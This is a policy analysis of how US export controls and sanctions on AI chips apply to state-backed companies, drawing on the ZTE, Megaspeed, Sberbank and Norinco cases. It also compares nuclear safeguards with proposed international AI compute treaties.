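The Russian government owns just over half of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which ran a cloud company called SberCloud. SberCloud's AI customers used two supercomputers built from Nvidia chips, Christofari and Christofari Neo. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and the US Treasury put blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April. Within months the bank gave up its stake in the cloud company, which took the name Cloud.ru and remained one of Russia's largest providers. On paper, at least, the change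 of owner took Cloud.ru outside the rule that extends sanctions to any company a sanctioned party owns half or more of.

The sanctions hurt Sberbank at first. Its profit fell from about 1.2 trillion rubles in 2021 to less than 0.3 trillion in 2022, then rose to a record 1.5 trillion in 2023. The shortage of AI chips lasted longer. In 2023 the bank's chief executive, German Gref, said graphics processors were the hardest kind of hardware for Russia to replace. Sberbank launched its own chatbot, GigaChat, that year.

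There is no sign that US sanctions changed whom Sberbank or its former cloud company would serve, even though Washington kept them in place and Nvidia's chips had few good substitutes. This may be because nobody asked the companies to change whom they served. Washington imposed the sanctions over the war in Ukraine, which no bank could end by changing its customer checks or replacing its managers.

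### The ban on ZTE

State-owned companies held a large part of ZTE's main shareholder, while private managers ran ZTE. For several years the company sold networks containing American parts to Iran in violation of US sanctions, and shipped equipment to North Korea. Employees hid records from investigators and from the accountants ZTE had hired to review its exports. BIS listed ZTE in March 2016 but gave it temporary licenses while it negotiated. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of $1.19 billion, of which it had to pay $892 million. BIS also prepared a denial order, which bars a company from receiving any goods covered by US export rules, but suspended it for seven years on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

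ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees who had taken part. In early 2018 it admitted that it had dismissed four senior managers but had not reprimanded the other 35 or cut their bonuses. BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018. The breach was far easier to prove than a violation inside a Chinese data center would be, because ZTE had signed an agreement and then admitted breaking it.

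American companies supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's equipment. Qualcomm made the processors for many of its phones, and a few specialized American companies made parts for its optical networks. On May 9 ZTE, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operations had ceased. While the ban was still in force, it announced plans for credit lines of 30 billion yuan from the Bank of China and $6 billion from the China Development Bank, both state-owned. This support, similar to what Ahn and Ludema describe in Russia, would have helped ZTE pay wages but couldn't get it any Qualcomm chips.

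Xi Jinping raised the case with Trump, who was negotiating with China over trade. On May 13 Trump tweeted that the two leaders were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast" and that too many jobs in China had been lost. The Commerce Department announced a settlement on June 7. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It had 30 days to replace its whole board and senior leadership, and for ten years it had to pay for compliance monitors that BIS would choose. The department lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan that year and made a profit of about 5 billion the next.

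Many members of Congress were furious. The Senate passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban, but the final law only kept federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment. Critics said Trump had rescued a company that had broken US law and lied about making amends. They also feared that Beijing would learn to treat any penalty as negotiable. The Halkbank case suggests they had a point, at least about how other governments would behave.

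But the settlement won more concessions from a Chinese company with state shareholders than any of the listings did. BIS put monitors inside ZTE, while it has nobody inside China Telecom. The results were imperfect. In October 2018, a federal judge in Texas, who had appointed a separate monitor, extended ZTE's probation for making false statements about the employees. In 2022 he found that ZTE had breached its probation again through a visa fraud scheme, but he imposed no new penalty and let the probation end.

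A cutoff stopped Fujian Jinhua as well as ZTE. In October 2018 BIS listed Jinhua, a state-backed memory-chip maker that was about to start production. American engineers left its factory, which depended on their companies' machines, and Jinhua could not begin production as planned. Jinhua had no earlier agreement with BIS and got no settlement, so the listing blocked its work without putting it under supervision.

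### The long wait to list Megaspeed

Alibaba rented many of its Nvidia chips abroad from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary that Alibaba set up in Singapore in 2023, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to $474 million in advance that June. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia servers to Indonesia and Malaysia the same month. It went on to buy about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other customer in Southeast Asia, and rented much of it to Alibaba.

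CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that Apex had paid around $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies and that such payments were common in the industry. If Apex did pay that much, Alibaba's money may have paid for much of the hardware. Renting the chips was legal at the time, but US investigators suspected that some had been smuggled into China, which would have been illegal.

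| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US and Singaporean agents inspect its sites |
| Later | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| November 13, 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent complains that Commerce hasn't listed Megaspeed |
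| November 23, 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies |

The 2025 inspection shows what a cooperative host state adds. American agents got into Megaspeed's sites with the help of local authorities, which they could not have done in Guangzhou. Global News reports that Singapore also had its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

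BIS said that the seven companies posed a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US interests, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. It is unclear which findings led BIS to list Apex. Daily Sabah reported that Alibaba promised to challenge the listing, calling it "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips." A week earlier, Megaspeed had said that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls.

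The listing probably did little to Alibaba's supply of computing power. Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months. Apex's role was to rent computing power, which a listing doesn't prevent. Alibaba loses more from the remote-access rule BIS released a week earlier.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged equipment to Apex as security for the deal, according to corporate records cited in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. If the subsidiary defaulted, Apex could try to claim the servers, but after the listing it would need a license that BIS would presumably refuse.

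This listing may have been the first time Washington used the Entity List against any part of Alibaba. Earlier in Trump's second term, officials had dropped a proposal to restrict Alibaba's cloud business, according to Hindustan Times.

### Listings that never came

BIS added an average of about 140 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2018 on, including 308 in 2024, according to Albertson and colleagues. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list in 2025, but that the administration had held off to avoid a new dispute with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. One source said officials had also identified dozens of Chinese companies that sold restricted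 Nvidia chips to universities but had not listed them. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool."

BIS replied that the Entity List was one of many tools it used every day. China's foreign ministry repeated its objections to the list. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted the view that the delay, if true, was a positive signal for US-China relations.

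In September 2025, BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which expanded the Entity List by more than 20,000 companies at once, according to The Wire China (2025). Relations with Beijing deteriorated suddenly, and China announced new limits on rare earths, which American factories need. After that, listing any large Chinese company risked the truce with Beijing, so the administration had reason to be cautious. A state-backed operator gains the most from this caution, because its government has the most reason to retaliate on its behalf.

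Listings also hurt American companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines US suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. According to Albertson and colleagues' summary, the suppliers lost market value, profits and jobs, while the Chinese companies replaced them with suppliers in China and elsewhere. The American companies will probably lobby for licenses and delays.

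### Chips licensed for companies under suspicion

The US government was also approving sales to some of the companies it was accusing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November 2026 that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that requests totaled 3.4 million chips, so BIS approved about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says support the Chinese military, and Alibaba is suing to be removed. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes former US official Chris McGuire, who called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for such companies.

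An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so Alibaba's 75,000 chips would have totaled almost 1.2 billion TPP. That is nearly 100 times what a foreign data center can now rent to a Chinese company without a license. Within days of the committee's disclosure, BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary over the risk that it would divert chips in Southeast Asia.

The two decisions make some sense together, because a licensed sale comes with conditions, BIS knows who is meant to have the chips, and the buyer has something to lose. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* quotes Nvidia saying the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes."

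Licenses give Washington leverage only if the chips are delivered. The disclosure marked the named orders as "not shipped," and in July Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The US government was also due to receive 25% of the proceeds, so it would lose money if it revoked a license to punish a buyer.

### What set ZTE apart

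ZTE depended on American parts for nearly everything it sold. It couldn't replace them in the time it had, and a handful of American companies could cut it off immediately. For the other companies, at least one of these conditions was missing, or Washington was slow to act.

| Case | Could it replace what it lost? | Who could cut it off | Did Washington follow through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Not within months | A few American suppliers | For 89 days, then a settlement |
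| Supercomputing centers, 2015 and 2021 | Yes, with delays | Intel, later TSMC | Yes |
| Huawei, from 2019 | Much of it, over several years | Many suppliers, then TSMC | Yes, with large exceptions |
| Inspur, from 2023 | Its subsidiaries could keep buying | Intel and Nvidia | Two years late for the subsidiaries |
| Sberbank's cloud, from 2022 | Only partly | Nvidia | Yes |
| Alibaba's Apex, 2026 | Partly, with Chinese chips | Nvidia | Late, and after licensing chips for Alibaba |

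Political will is the hardest condition to judge in ZTE's case, because Trump gave way in under a month. It helped that BIS had made the decision in advance. ZTE had already agreed to a suspended denial order, so officials only had to activate it when ZTE admitted the breach. The 2018 settlement used another suspended order, along with money in escrow. Listing Megaspeed, by contrast, required a new decision during a trade truce.

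Washington also set terms that ZTE could meet by paying a fine, dismissing its board and letting monitors in, just as En+ could meet its terms by reducing Oleg Deripaska's stake. By 2018 ZTE had sold phones and networks around the world for years and badly wanted to continue, and Beijing was willing to let it accept the terms. Sberbank had no comparable way to get its sanctions lifted, and it is hard to see what China Telecom could offer if Beijing forbade it to accept American monitors.

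A Chinese state-owned cloud today meets few of these conditions. It sells mostly at home, can order Chinese chips, and has no agreement with BIS to violate. Alibaba comes closer because it still wants Nvidia's chips and does business abroad, but it has had years to prepare. G42 is closest to ZTE's position in 2018. It has removed its Huawei equipment and depends on American chips, which it could lose if BIS lets its approval lapse in April 2027.

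## Whether a state will restrain its own operator

ZTE could accept American monitors in 2018 because Beijing allowed it to. Any arrangement that covers state-backed operators requires at least that much cooperation from their governments, and usually more, such as opening a building to inspectors or fining a company the government owns. Governments sometimes act against their own companies, but they seem to do so less readily than against private ones, even when enforcing their own laws.

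### Public regulators and public owners

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public facilities and similar private ones comply with two American environmental laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public bodies such as cities own some power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and private companies own others, but the same rules apply to all of them. The study uses government records on more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) summarizes the findings.

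| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| A power plant or hospital was out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| It committed a high-priority violation | 20% more likely |
| Regulators fined it after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Regulators imposed some punitive sanction | 1% less likely |
| A water utility broke a health standard | 14% more often |
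| It failed to test its water or report the results properly | 29% more likely |
| Regulators took formal action against it after a violation | 3% less likely |

Apart from fines, the differences in enforcement are small. The widest gap is in testing and reporting, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on an operator's own records.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that enforcement against a public body is less effective and harder for the regulator. A city-owned waterworks won't go out of business, and a fine only moves money from one public budget to another. Its manager needs politicians' approval to raise prices to pay for new equipment. If the regulator insists, the mayor can complain to the governor. Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the results, and public utilities may differ from private ones in ways the records don't capture, such as having older pipes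 or poorer customers.

China Telecom is in much the same position as the waterworks, since a fine would move money from one state account to another. The American regulators had a law to enforce, but Chinese regulators have no such law for restricted chips, so the gap between public and private companies is probably wider in China.

Studies of pollution control in China suggest that a state may be reluctant to restrain its own companies. In *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation*, Wang, Mamingi and colleagues (2003) found that state-owned factories had more bargaining power than private ones when local officials collected pollution charges. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) argue that local officials are only part of the problem, because the central government also shields its national champions. Executives' rank can also hinder enforcement. The chairman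 of China Telecom ranks as a vice minister, above most officials who might inspect the company.

A Chinese regulator once investigated China Telecom. In November 2011 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said on state television that it was examining whether China Telecom and China Unicom had abused their dominance of the broadband market by overcharging rivals for access. The companies faced fines of up to 10% of their revenue. A newspaper run by the industry ministry attacked the broadcast. Within weeks both companies asked the NDRC to suspend the case and promised better connections and lower prices. The NDRC never announced a fine.

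Beijing has been much harsher with Alibaba. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its platforms. That December the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told it about a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. These cases show that Beijing can discipline a cloud operator quickly when the operator offends the Chinese government itself, but they are too few to show that having private founders explains the harsher treatment.

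A government may shut down an investigation that threatens it, as Turkey's did. In December 2013 Turkish police arrested the head of Halkbank, the state-run bank that American prosecutors later charged, and found $4.5 million in shoeboxes at his home. The government removed or reassigned the police and prosecutors on the case, and the new prosecutors dropped it the following year. If Washington had then asked Turkey to investigate the bank, the request would have gone to the same government that had just ended the investigation.

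### Norinco

Export control offers a more hopeful precedent. China North Industries Corporation, or Norinco, is a state-owned arms maker that also sells vehicles, explosives and oil equipment. In May 2003 the United States banned imports of its products for two years, accusing it of helping Iran's missile program. The Arms Control Association reported that a State Department official called this "chapter 20 in an ongoing story," and that the United States imposed no penalty on the Chinese government. Further sanctions in December 2005 barred US agencies from buying from Norinco and stopped sales of American military goods to it, according to Iran Watch's *China North Industries Corporation (NORINCO)*.

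Norinco's behavior then seems to have improved. According to a 2008 American embassy cable (WikiLeaks 2008), a Norinco executive told diplomats that the company had been the first in China to set up an internal compliance program, and that the program "is not for show." Another executive said Norinco had given up $70 million of sales to "sensitive countries." Nobody outside Norinco had checked these claims, and the company was making them to the government that kept sanctioning it.

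Outside evidence gives some support to the broader trend. Testimony published by Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, describes Chinese state-owned companies as increasingly observing nonproliferation norms in their nuclear exports, although some recent deals still did harm. Private traders became the larger worry. The United States first sanctioned Li Fangwei, a businessman from Dalian, in 2004 for supplying Iran's missile program, and he was still trading from China when American prosecutors charged him in 2014. State ownership may have helped, since Beijing could give orders to Norinco's managers more easily than it could find and stop every small trader.

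Scholars disagree about how much American pressure contributed to the improvement. Medeiros (2007), in *Reluctant Restraint*, gives much of the credit to two decades of American policy that combined sanctions with inducements such as access to nuclear technology and satellite launches. He also credits changes within China, where leaders came to see proliferation as against their interests and a group of officials specialized in arms control. China Research Center's *Challenge and Change in Chinese Export Controls and Industry Compliance* puts more weight on trade, arguing that senior officials wanted China to join the advanced industrial countries and accepted that this required controlling sensitive exports. China's commerce ministry issued guidance on company compliance programs in August 2007.

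The order of events in Norinco's case matters for AI chips because repeated sanctions since the 1990s hadn't been enough by themselves to restrain the company. Beijing published its own rules on missile exports in August 2002, after what the Arms Control Association describes as extensive prodding by Washington. Norinco then had a Chinese rule to obey, and its managers could refuse an Iranian customer by citing their own government. The sanctions probably still gave a company with foreign ambitions a reason to take the new rules seriously.

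The case of Great Wall Industry, a state-owned satellite launch company, suggests that offering a way out of sanctions also helps. Bush administration officials had called both companies part of China's "serial proliferator" problem, according to the Arms Control Association. Treasury froze Great Wall's American assets in 2006 and lifted the sanctions two years later, after the company set up a compliance program with an American law firm.

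A compliance program commits a company only to the rules that the program covers. Norinco promises to support China's international commitments and United Nations resolutions, according to DefenseMirror's *China's NORINCO Announces Policy Against WMD Proliferation*. In 2022, it shipped 1,000 rifles to a Russian company, according to customs records that Politico obtained, but the shipment broke neither the commitments nor the resolutions. A similar program at China Telecom would not cover H100s, because China has made no commitment about them.

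It might even be risky for a Chinese company to go further. On November 30, 2026, the US government warned American companies in China that they could face penalties there for complying with US export controls, according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report on WPXI. China's commerce ministry called the warning a smear. If American companies have to worry about obeying US rules in China, a manager at China Telecom has far more reason to worry about it.

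### China's bar on foreign chips

Beijing is already restraining its state-owned operators in one respect, for its own reasons. In November 2025, Reuters reported that regulators had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that sites less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would judge projects further along case by case, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Most Chinese data centers have received some state money, so the order could affect many companies besides the state telecom operators, though Reuters' sources were unsure whether it applied nationally.

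The order stopped some projects before construction began, including one in a northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips. That project could have been one of the Xinjiang and Qinghai sites whose plans Bloomberg found. If so, Beijing's industrial policy stopped a project that BIS couldn't.

Beijing also kept state companies from buying H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale to China. In January 2026 officials were preparing to let private companies buy the chips for commercial use but to exclude the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises, citing security concerns, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Days later they told some technology companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research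 laboratories.

That exception fits badly with the American rules. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army had bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It isn't clear whether Chinese officials had approved the purchase. But Beijing regards university laboratories as deserving buyers, while Washington worries that they work for the army.

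Chinese officials and BIS agree about some cases and disagree about others.

| Case | US rules | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| A state telecom company installs smuggled B300s in a new state-funded data center | Forbid it | Forbids it, at least where the 2025 order applies |
| Alibaba buys licensed H200s | Allow it, within the license | Allows small numbers, with approval |
| A private company buys smuggled B300s with its own money | Forbid it | The purchase is legal, though Beijing has told companies to stop smuggling |
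| Alibaba rents 1,000 B200s in Malaysia | Require a license | No known bar |
| A state telecom company installs Huawei's Ascend 910C chips | BIS warned in 2025 that using them risks a violation | Encourages it |

In the last row, Beijing's preferred solution may itself break American rules. BIS presumes that Huawei's Ascend chips rely on American technology obtained without a license, so a Chinese operator that replaces its Nvidia chips with Huawei's may end one violation and commit another. Washington would probably still prefer the Huawei chips, since each one SMIC makes for China Telecom is unavailable to other Chinese buyers.

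The third row is uncertain. Thubron reports that China ordered companies to stop smuggling restricted chips into the country, and in October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major ports were checking shipments for Nvidia chips. Customs officers can seize undeclared goods without meaning to enforce American law. Still, lenders in Shanghai were accepting Blackwell servers as collateral for loans around the same time, so officials hadn't stopped the trade.

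The 32 B300s on China Telecom's network could show whether Beijing is serious about restraining the company. If the chips belong to China Telecom and sit in a new state-funded data center, it has ignored its own government. The industry ministry could ask for the customer's name and get it the same day, but there is no public sign that it has asked.

### How the bar could be lifted

Beijing introduced these limits to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce its dependence on American hardware. It relaxed some of them within months when they started causing problems. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported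 that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that analysts still expected it to pursue self-sufficiency.

By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to Goel in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The Financial Times put the American limit at 100,000 per company, so Beijing was letting in roughly a tenth of what Washington allowed. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and the NDRC, the agency that had once investigated China Telecom, had to approve each purchase.

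None of these reports mentions any easing for state-owned companies. Whether that lasts depends largely on how well Chinese chips perform. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at a consulting firm, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Zhipu's next large model was already late, and one source thought the American rule on remote access could push it into 2027.

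If Chinese chips fall short, Beijing could let state operators buy H200s, or overlook their purchases of better chips. American chips would then be most valuable to those operators, so Washington would most want to keep them out of China. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) said a long halt in H200 shipments could instead speed the move to domestic chips.

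### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia have taken steps that look more like deliberate enforcement. In February 2025 Singapore's police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with the servers they sold. A minister said the servers, which probably contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia.

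Lying to a supplier to get its goods is a crime in Singapore, even if the supplier asked because of another country's export rules. Singapore could therefore prosecute without enforcing American law or changing its stated position that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. In theory, a Chinese prosecutor could use fraud law the same way if a buyer had lied to a Chinese seller, but a seller who knows he is handling smuggled chips hasn't been deceived.

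Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act, along with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. A trader who sends H100s from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit now breaks Malaysian law, which the local authorities can enforce.

Neither government was acting against a company it had promoted. The men charged in Singapore were private individuals, and Megaspeed, whose sites Singaporean and American agents inspected in 2025, was a young private company with a Chinese customer. Both countries also need American chips and export a great deal to the United States. A complaint about Singtel would be a harder test for Singapore. Singtel rents out Nvidia chips, and its largest shareholder is Temasek, the state investment company.

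Malaysia faced a mild version of that test in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI project on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement within a day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's. The government gave way easily, but it had invested very little. It might be more stubborn about a national data center that already served hospitals and ministries.

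Both countries now need a license for advanced chips despite having cooperated. The Commerce Department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). BIS may be right about the risk, but a government deciding whether to move against a well-connected operator might look at Singapore's experience and doubt that Washington would reward it for doing so.

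### How nuclear inspectors get into state-owned plants

Singapore and Malaysia acted alone. A treaty would bind several governments to the same rules and let outsiders check compliance. The best-known example is the nuclear safeguards system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which regularly inspects plants that governments own.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all its nuclear material. The country sets up a national office to collect records from every plant and report the quantities to the agency. Inspectors visit the plants, measure the material, compare it with the reports, and leave seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. If the figures don't match, the IAEA demands an explanation from the government. Its board can declare the country in breach and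 refer it to the UN Security Council.

Ownership of the plant makes little difference, because the government has already consented to inspections. If the government turns the inspectors away, it breaks its promise, whereas China can refuse a BIS inspector without breaking a promise.

The system has worked well in Brazil and Argentina, neither of which has built a nuclear weapon. Both countries had run secret nuclear programs through state bodies and distrusted each other. In 1991 they created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and signed a joint agreement with the IAEA. In 2004, as Brazil's state-owned nuclear fuel company prepared to open an enrichment plant at Resende, the government hid the centrifuges behind panels, saying their design was a commercial secret. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on a way to check the plant without full sight of the machines,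 and it opened in 2006.

A cloud operator would have a similar worry about trade secrets, since inspectors in a data center might see customers' models. The Resende case suggests that negotiators can sometimes resolve this worry, at least where inspectors have uranium to measure.

The system failed in North Korea, where inspectors detected a violation but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. North Korea let IAEA inspectors into its state-run Yongbyon complex in 1992 and reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council. A deal with the United States froze the complex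 in 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Treaties on AI compute

The most detailed proposal to apply similar rules to AI chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Governments would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring.

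BIS's limit on remote access, about 760 H100s, is nearly 50 times higher than the treaty's threshold. The 32 B300s on China Telecom's network, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, would be well above that threshold. China would have to declare them and explain whose they were, or break its own promise.

This would also avoid the weakness that Konisky and Teodoro identified. China's industry ministry would still check China Telecom, and might still be lenient, but foreign inspectors would check the ministry's figures. Signed reports from the chips could serve as evidence, if engineers can make them secure. Undeclared clusters would remain a danger, because a cluster just over the limit could fit in an ordinary office basement, whereas nuclear plants are few and hard to hide.

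A treaty would bind American operators too. Chinese or international inspectors would expect access to data centers that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI use, some of which also serve the American military. The nuclear system offers little guidance, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons. The United States accepts IAEA inspections voluntarily, at sites it selects, and excludes anything connected with national security. China is unlikely to open China Telecom's data centers on terms that let Washington choose which American ones inspectors see.

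Washington would also have to restrain its own national champions, and its recent dealings with Nvidia aren't encouraging. According to a House committee's summary, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress on December 2, 2026 that the Commerce Department had shown the company its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China early in the year. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed their views to US officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, also allowed Teter to speak to enforcement officials about their open investigation of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's largest customers. The officials told him that sharing information about the investigation would be "highly unusual." Regulators often consult industry before writing conditions, but a foreign government could reasonably ask whether BIS would promptly report an American company's violation.

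### The US–China dialogue after the Shenzhen summit

The two governments are far from negotiating such a treaty. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had met to create the dialogue so that each side could notify the other of threats.

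On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to discuss testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He didn't say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). None of these measures would require either government to inspect a data center or discipline a company. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

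Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after BIS released its rule on remote access. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

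The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The shared principle could still be a starting point, since China's missile rules also followed years of talks that produced little on paper.

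Trump has given mixed signals about going further. Mint, citing Fox News, reported that he said both leaders wanted regulations, and Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he said the two countries could set up safeguards together. But he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would seem to rule out international inspectors in American data centers. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, less than a month before the trade truce runs out on January 10.
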